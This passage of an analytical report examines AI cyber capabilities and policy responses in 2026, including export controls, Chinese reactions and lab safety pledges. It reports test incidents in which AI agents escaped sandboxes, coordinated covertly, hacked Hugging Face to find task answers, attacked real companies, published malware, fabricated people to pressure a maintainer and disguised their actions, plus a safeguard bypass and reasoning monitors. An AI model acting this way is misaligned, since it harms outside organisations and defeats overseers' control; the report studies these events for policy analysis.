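Benincasa was more concerned about Chinese law, which requires companies and researchers to report flaws to government agencies before disclosing them publicly. When a Chinese company uses AI to find a flaw in Windows, China's intelligence services may learn of it before most of the people who need the fix. That law also predates Mythos, but it becomes more valuable to the state as AI tools get better at finding flaws.

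### June: the US government cuts off the defenders' tool

The most drastic reaction came from the US government. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, in or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

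| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general release | Open to selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | US government approves access for a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls; Anthropic still arranging access for other partners |
| 1 July | Back on sale worldwide | Access restored |

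The order cited national security, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Knobloch's German news report, *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*, mentions fear of Chinese espionage as the trigger. Both accounts could be true, since officials would worry most about a bypass that Chinese hackers could use.

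Anthropic tested whether the bypass had exposed capabilities that other models lacked. It reports that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) says that many people in AI and cybersecurity also questioned what made these models uniquely risky.

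If Anthropic's tests are right, the order took a tool away from defenders but didn't deprive attackers of anything the Amazon report had revealed. The government's case is stronger if it feared that a larger bypass might follow. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities. Officials who have just seen a small bypass, and can't tell how far it is from a large one, might reasonably want a pause. But as Anthropic pointed out, that reasoning would apply to every frontier model.

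To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised to let the government test important new models and their safeguards before release, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

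The order did little damage to the defenders' head start. American partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks of a lead that Anthropic expected to last at least six months, and the order did not cover its older models, including Mythos Preview. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security companies, just as Anthropic was hoping to give more of them access. Defenders that rely on someone else's restricted model have to plan for losing it without notice.

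This reaction is clearly linked to Mythos. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind an executive order on advanced AI, which President Trump issued on 2 June. That means the work began in about the third week of April. But the model's capability mattered more than which company had built it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly comparable to Mythos Preview, so without Anthropic the government would probably have faced the same decision a few months later.

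### June: 360 and Z.ai promise a Chinese Mythos

On 24 June news outlets reported that 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, had presented two new tools in a speech in Beijing, one that looks for flaws in software and one that automates defence. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes him as saying that a weapon able to shift the balance between attack and defence "must not be left solely in the hands of others". He called Mythos a "cyber-nuclear" weapon and wanted China to have an equivalent deterrent.

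Zhou estimated that the best Chinese models were 20 to 30% behind the best Western ones, but didn't say what that measured. He said China couldn't wait for its models to catch up, and that 360 was compensating with teams of AI agents, ordinary security tools and human expertise. He said the company's new flaw-finding tool had flagged 3,432 vulnerabilities, but nobody outside the company had tested it.

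He also used the American order as evidence. He argued that Fable 5 was a weakened, civilian version of Mythos, and that the United States had restricted it because anyone who broke its safeguards might get the full capability. In his view, Washington wanted a monopoly. The order therefore gave a Chinese company a reason to urge its government to buy Chinese products.

The nuclear comparison is poor because a state can reveal that it has missiles without making them useless, but once it reveals an exploit, the other side can patch the flaw. A state could advertise a powerful model and keep its exploits secret, which would warn rivals that it can retaliate. That would not deter criminals, who have no power grid to attack in return and are hard to identify.

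Zhou's speech is good evidence that Mythos changed how 360 sells its products, but weaker evidence that Mythos changed what 360 builds. The company was already working on AI agents for finding flaws before April, and it profits when the government is frightened. Mythos may still have brought 360 more money or attention from officials, who had their own reasons to be alarmed.

The other promise came from Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai. Elon Musk had said that China would probably match Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027, but Shen reports that Tang expected it to do so before the end of 2026. ChinaTalk and The Decoder describe the same forecast as being about a Mythos-class model, a difference that matters when judging whether Tang was right.

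By early December, Tang's forecast had come true for one dangerous skill, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits much as Mythos Preview could. Its average score across cyber tests was probably still slightly below Mythos Preview's. The forecast looks less accurate if it means matching the newer Fable 5 in everything. Anthropic had also moved on to newer models by then.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the model that prompted Musk's exchange with Tang, ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so it must have begun most of the work before the announcement. Mythos is more likely to have influenced GLM-5.3, because Z.ai had five months to redirect its research towards exploits. But Z.ai already wanted a model that programs as well as Claude, and hacking ability tends to come with programming skill.

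China was short of computing power before Mythos, and the shortage would have weakened any Chinese attempt to respond with a much larger training run. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, attributes the shortage to American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on chip-making technology. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin describes it as manageable, though engineers have to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips.

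In October DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL ahead of a planned stock-market listing. Mythos may have had little to do with the investment, since investors had good commercial reasons to back one of China's best-known AI companies anyway.

### Allies look for alternatives

The American order also made no exception for allies. It covered "any foreign national", even though Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Project Glasswing had just expanded to organisations in more than 15 countries. Under the order, a foreign power company that had joined to protect its network needed permission from Washington as well as from Anthropic.

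In the same month, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a rare joint warning that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. Axios links the alarm partly to the rapid progress of Chinese and Japanese models. The alliance urged company boards to test their defences under pressure and to use AI to strengthen them. Organisations can do most of that with models already on sale, so the alliance was not calling for a bigger model.

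Japan's Sakana AI advertised Fugu Ultra, a system that switches between AI models, as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", because the service can keep running if it loses access to one model. The slogan fits the events of June, but Sakana had presumably been developing the product for some time. Fugu Ultra would still have to rely on weaker models if Washington restricted all the leading American ones at once.

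The Italian company Domyn announced Europa, an open-source frontier model that it says will support all 24 official languages of the European Union. The American order probably helped Domyn's sales pitch more than it changed the company's plans. Domyn has worked with Nvidia on a supercomputer, which takes far longer than two months to plan and build, and a European model that handles Maltese and Estonian would have customers even without the order.

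These cases suggest that cutting off access may have encouraged rivals more than Mythos itself did. In April, a foreign company could hope that Anthropic would give it access or soon sell something similar. After the cutoff on the evening of Friday 12 June, it knew that the American government might take the model away. If Anthropic had built the same model and kept it available to vetted allies, with Washington's firm agreement, those allies would have had less reason to look elsewhere.

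### July: Beijing considers restrictions of its own

On 7 July Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June whether to limit foreign access to the country's best models. According to Knobloch's summary, the talks covered both closed and open models, but possibly only future ones. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology a crime under national security law.

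Two sources told Reuters that Chinese authorities were deeply concerned about Mythos and feared that the US government would use it against China. Trivium China, a research firm, thinks Beijing wanted a power like the one Washington had just used (*Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models*, 2026). FDD, an American think tank critical of China, adds in *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) that the Chinese government was worried about what its own companies' models could do.

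China was already tightening its hold on AI for other reasons. In late April it vetoed Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese start-up Manus, and its review of the deal had begun earlier. In May it extended travel restrictions to leading AI staff at private companies, though Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) notes that China had limited some people's travel for years. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a second report on the June talks, which says officials wanted to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups. Without Mythos, Beijing would probably still have restricted AI exports, but it might have paid less attention to hacking.

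Chinese experts and officials also showed interest in safety controls. In May, legal experts proposed sorting open-source models into tiers. Developers of simple models would only have to notify the authorities. Advanced models would need a security review, and the most capable would stay private or within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the proposal. In June, Zhou Haibing, vice-chairman of China's planning commission, said China would manage AI's risks and explore international cooperation on oversight.

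President Xi Jinping returned to the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. He praised openness, but called for emergency plans and early warning of risks, and said AI must remain under human control. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports disagreement among the newsletter's writers about how much of this was sincere. One suspected that the remarks on openness were aimed at a foreign audience. Another thought that a leadership this cautious would not simply release a dangerous model.

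The writers also predicted what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. Three put the chance of a staged release like Project Glasswing between 45% and 65%. In such a release, they expected China's spy agency to use the period of exclusive access to find flaws it could exploit abroad while government ministries repaired their own systems. A fourth, Irene Zhang, thought the government would most likely keep the model secret.

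So far, events have mostly followed the outcome the group considered less likely, in which the company simply publishes the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, about a week after the Reuters report, with no visible government scrutiny. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 the same way in the autumn. A government that regarded these models as weapons would have had good reason to stop either release. Perhaps officials judged the models too weak to matter, or cared more about worldwide sales.

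### September and October: talks and a draft law

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese bank, for example, a warning through the channel could stop Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

Mythos may have made the talks more urgent. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. But the two countries had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and President Biden and Xi agreed that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, both governments gained another reason to want a hotline. Some dialogue was likely even without Mythos, though perhaps later and with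 less to discuss.

Officials who think a rival's model could harm them may want a similar model, a way to prevent accidents, or both. China and the United States chose both, so their talks don't prove that either side slowed down.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The list is not final, but companies must already register before exporting any of them.

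Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country. That is believable for much of the list. Seventeen of the technologies belong to biomedicine or solar power, where Mythos is irrelevant, and China has used the list before to keep valuable technology at home. Some of the AI entries seem less routine. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview became famous for these abilities, and their inclusion is the best evidence that the model changed Chinese policy.

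If China enforced such rules strictly, they could delay publication instead of setting off a race to publish. Criminals depend on open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. If Beijing had kept the next model with Mythos-like skills private for a year, defenders everywhere would have had up to a year more to repair their software before criminals could download a comparable tool. But they would have gained no extra time against China's own hackers, who could have had the model to themselves.

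The draft seems unlikely to go that far. It exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes an account linked to China's state broadcaster as saying that most AI technology will remain free to export. DeepSeek and MiniMax have reportedly completed the new registration and gained the right to publish their models and license them overseas. Registration gives officials a chance to object before a company publishes its next model, but it can't bring back GLM-5.3, which anyone could download within a week of the draft.

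## When the defender's own system does the attacking

Premise 3 assumes that a careful builder can keep its own system under control while using its lead to protect people. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute discovered that models in their own tests had also attacked outsiders.

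### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to attack a piece of software and retrieve hidden text. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it explained that it had left out the filters that normally block high-risk hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

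OpenAI had meant the AI agents to work separately and offline. Instead, they set up an improvised message board, shared discoveries, got onto the internet and searched for answers to their tasks. Some worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the solutions, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this partly to tasks that were too hard. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

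Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel in one week. Some agents that found the message board refused to join in and described the activity as unethical in their written reasoning.

The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the hidden text, but some had read online that the test also checked how a model found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

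The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got login details for the company's messaging system. They also used other people's accounts on four other services and took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. Three days later, unusual activity inside OpenAI's network set off an alarm there, and the company connected the two events the next day. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, The Decoder reports. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model running on its own computers to help contain and investigate the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its restricted cyber models only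 afterwards. The episode is a small piece of evidence against premise 2, since the defender managed with a weaker model than the attacker's.

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. One of its teams had noticed the message board in late May, during training, and forbidden internet access. But the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise how serious the problem was. Their staff repaired the affected system, testing resumed, and by 8 July agents were online again.

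OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It estimated that its existing monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had not been running them on these tests. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

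### Incidents at Anthropic and in a government laboratory

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations, the earliest in April. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing had not noticed the break-ins. An outside firm had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the firm and Anthropic had left them connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that the tests were offline.

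In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It attacked the real company instead, copying user data and deleting records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In a third, a research model broke into a company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

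Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet they had reached was simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September. By then it had found a fourth case, from January, and had scanned about 481 million records without finding anything else as serious. Anthropic now attributes the first three incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on.

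Anthropic's researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the systems were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This makes the incidents more worrying for premise 3, because a company can close an internet connection left open by mistake and still have a model that explains away warning signs, which will be dangerous the next time someone makes a mistake.

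The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

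The institute ended the tests within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. It admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

### Why measuring the danger creates it

To find out whether a model could help an attacker, a developer has to get the model to attack something. If a filter blocks the attempt, the developer learns how well the filter works, but not what someone could do after stealing the model and removing the filter. Testers therefore switch off safeguards, set very hard tasks and let the model work for many hours. As a result, the defender's own system is usually the first to use a new hacking ability at full strength, and it does so with fewer safeguards than any customer's copy.

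Hacking tests are especially likely to go wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that these tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that runs 100,000 tests has an 88% chance of at least one incident. The true rate depends heavily on the conditions, as the AI Security Institute's much higher figure suggests.

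Better models are also harder to contain, since they may find weaknesses that older models missed. Anthropic now has the new model try to escape under close human supervision before the real tests begin. This should reveal more weaknesses, but it also tests a dangerous ability, so it needs good containment too.

Some of the danger arises before testing. OpenAI's agents first used the unauthorised message board during training, in May. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not go as far.

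Haste makes such flaws more likely. Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It then froze the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. A developer that hurries to lengthen its head start therefore risks training a more reckless model and having less time to contain it.

### An extra attacker or an early warning

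Critics can argue that a defender who cannot contain its system has added an attacker, as happened when one of OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July. Their case is stronger because Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, it described another pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted material on a public website (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

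Defenders of the practice reply that someone was going to discover this behaviour, and that a laboratory was the best place to discover it. AISI says it exists to find such dangers before developers deploy more capable models widely. OpenAI expects other models, including open-weight ones, to have similar abilities soon. Anthropic searched old records for victims and published a report, which a criminal whose agent attacked the wrong company would not do. Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had kept quiet.

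The incidents also led to better containment. OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use software tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic has installed a filter that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, and it requires outside testers to check that their test environments are sealed. Both companies also paused some training.

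But many of these precautions were available before the accidents. OpenAI already had the monitors, and Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It is encouraging that ordinary care could have prevented much of the damage, but the lapses weaken premise 3, because the argument relies on these developers being careful.

Anthropic's later tests suggest that its models have improved, but not enough. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking system did catch the behaviour.

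Defenders of testing have their strongest reply once a dangerous model exists, because testing it is clearly better than releasing it untested. Whether anyone should have built it is a separate question. If other developers would soon have built a similar model, an early accident at a company that publishes its mistakes may prevent a worse one. Otherwise, building the model led to an accident without that benefit.

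Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said that no company working in secret would solve AI safety, and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company hosts open models, so broad access would serve its interests, but its experience supports his view because it had to respond to the attack without the restricted tools that OpenAI later gave it.

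### The European Commission's planned investigations

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisations in the European Union. Officially, the Commission is still assessing their replies, but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January.

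The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce the risks of their models, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the law can be applied this way.

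If the Act applies only after release, it will not cover a model during the period when its developer knows least about it and has switched off the most safeguards. Regulators will also have little chance to check whether a developer is careful enough to be trusted with a lead.

### Adding accidents to the balance

A head start is worth having only if the harm it prevents exceeds the expected harm from the defender's own system plus any harm from helping attackers. In the earlier example, building the system gives attackers the capability in month 18 instead of month 24, and they do one unit of harm a month until month 36. Even if the defender's system causes no accidents, the head start has to cut that monthly harm by more than a third to be worth having.

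Now suppose that building also brings a probability p of an accident that does A units of harm. The reduction needed to break even becomes

(6 + p × A) / 18

The 6 stands for the six extra months of attacks, and the 18 for the total number of months in which attackers are active.

| Chance of an accident (p) | Harm if it happens (A) | Expected harm (p × A) | Cut in attackers' harm needed to break even |
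|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 50% |
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 100% |

Frequent small accidents barely change the result, but a rare disaster can outweigh everything else. In the last row, even a head start that stopped every attack would only break even. The 2026 incidents resemble the second row because they were numerous but did limited damage. They are a poor guide to how likely the disaster in the last row is, but they show that developers can misjudge what their models will do.

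The calculation also adds up harm to different people. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI should take the risk, and OpenAI would earn most of the profit if the model succeeded.

A developer can reduce the risk by using some of its lead to take precautions. OpenAI says its new controls have significantly delayed its research. Suppose a defender uses two months of a six-month lead to improve containment, which halves the chance of an accident in the third row to 5%. If attackers still get the capability in month 18, the cut needed to break even falls from 50% to 42%. The delay is worthwhile if the shorter head start reduces the defender's protection by less than eight percentage points.

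## Safety promises that depend on rivals, and attempts to slow down together

A developer that slows down to take precautions loses some of its lead over rivals. In 2023 Anthropic promised to accept that loss whatever other companies did. It withdrew most of the promise in February 2026, reasoning that stopping alone might leave the world less safe. By the end of November it was delaying its next model anyway and asking for laws that would slow its rivals too.

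### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. If that protection wasn't ready, the company had to stop building more capable models until it was.

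Even then, Anthropic's policy had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, if AI could help in the defence. From October 2024, Anthropic also said it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. The normal rule was still that Anthropic would stop even if nobody else did.

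Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a minor revision from April, gives the reasoning. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

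Premise 1 is that others will build the dangerous capability no matter what careful developers do. It had become company policy, although it is least convincing when applied to a leading developer like Anthropic.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic thinks any company with a model that could automate most AI research should be able to protect that model from well-resourced attackers, including malicious employees. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, and publish reports on the remaining risk. It says it cannot commit to meeting the higher standard alone.

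Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it released version 3. First, its tests rarely gave clear results. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the required protection, such as RAND's highest level of security, without government help.

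Only the last of these shows that a company might be unable to keep the old promise. Unclear tests are a reason for more caution, and Anthropic had added safeguards when it was unsure. Its review of the old policy also contains evidence that acting alone can work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such plans. But publishing a policy is much easier than pausing, so rivals that adopted similar policies might not have matched a long delay.

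The research organisation GovAI welcomes the change, with reservations, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic wouldn't keep. It also values the new public reports, although they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

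### When Anthropic would still stop

Anthropic kept some promises about delay, but made them depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
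| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| At least one close rival can't show that its model is safe | Nothing specific, though Anthropic may still choose to delay |

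"Highly capable" means a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has roughly doubled the rate of progress in AI. Anthropic may be near that threshold. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch, the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because Anthropic used its own AI for research. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR considered important, citing commercial sensitivity.

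Even after crossing the threshold, Anthropic would have to delay only if it also had a clear lead, which it has rarely had over OpenAI, or good evidence that all its close rivals were safe. Such evidence is hard to get. If there were five close rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of proving its model safe, there would be only a 33% chance that all five did. The most likely case is that at least one close rival can't show that its model is safe, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case.

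Even when Anthropic is well ahead, the promise lapses as its lead disappears. If rivals are four months behind and keep working, they will catch up in about four months, whether or not Anthropic has solved the safety problem by then.

The company has made it somewhat harder to use its rivals as an excuse. If it decides to go ahead with a dangerous model largely because other companies' models already create much of the risk, it must publish a report explaining the comparison. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses most of the board, must both approve the report. But the company's own leaders still make the comparison.

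Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. In April, it stated explicitly that it could pause in any circumstances, even if the policy didn't require it (Anthropic, 2026). The July revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead. The company can therefore be more careful than its rules require, but outsiders can't hold it to that.

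### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had already said in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to everyone, so its own safeguards could then prevent less of that danger.

To use the clause, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions rule out relaxing the rules because of a rumour, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

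Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was planning to revise its safety rules, so whatever replaces the 2025 framework may not include the clause.

### How conditional standards fall, and how they can rise

If every developer ties its safety standards to its rivals', standards can fall even though no developer wants them to. Suppose two developers both want safeguards at 80 on a scale of 100, but each promises only to match the other. They can see each other's products and accidents but not most of each other's precautions, so each underestimates the other's safeguards by a tenth. Both cut theirs to 72, then to 65, and after five rounds they are at 47.

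OpenAI's promise to stay *above* its rivals would stop this slide. If each developer aimed for safeguards a fifth stronger than its rival's appeared to be, both would aim for 86 in the first round, so neither would have a reason to drop below 80. But the rule gives little protection against a careless rival. If the rival's safeguards are at 30 but appear to be at 27, a developer can cut its own to about 32 and still satisfy the rule.

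Conditional promises can also help developers stop together. Suppose two developers each value a joint pause at 3, continuing together at 1, continuing while the other pauses at 4, and pausing alone at 0. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 1. Now suppose each promises to pause for as long as it can see the other pausing. Neither can race ahead for long, because the other would notice and resume. The choice is then between 3 and 1, so both should pause.

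Both kinds of promise depend on a rival's behaviour. Under OpenAI's clause, a careless rival can lead OpenAI to lower its own high standard. A promise to pause if others do lets developers who are already racing stop without fear of stopping alone, but it works only if they can quickly tell when someone has cheated.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a less formal way to raise standards, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This seems likely to work for precautions that recruits care about and that require little sacrifice, but less likely to persuade a company to give up months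 of progress.

Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, so he doesn't believe the gains in safety justify the race. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

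This is a strong objection to using the "Race to the Top" as a reason to lead. If Anthropic would lose only some of its influence over safety by coming second, but would take much of the pressure off its rivals, the public may be better off with Anthropic in second place. How much the pressure would ease depends on who came first.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work three times in about six weeks. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

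During that second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays an account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

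The two pauses lasted about 25 days in all and seem to have set OpenAI back only modestly. UK AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, losing all 25 days would mean OpenAI's model could handle tasks about 11% shorter than it otherwise would. The true loss was probably smaller, because the August pause covered only some training.

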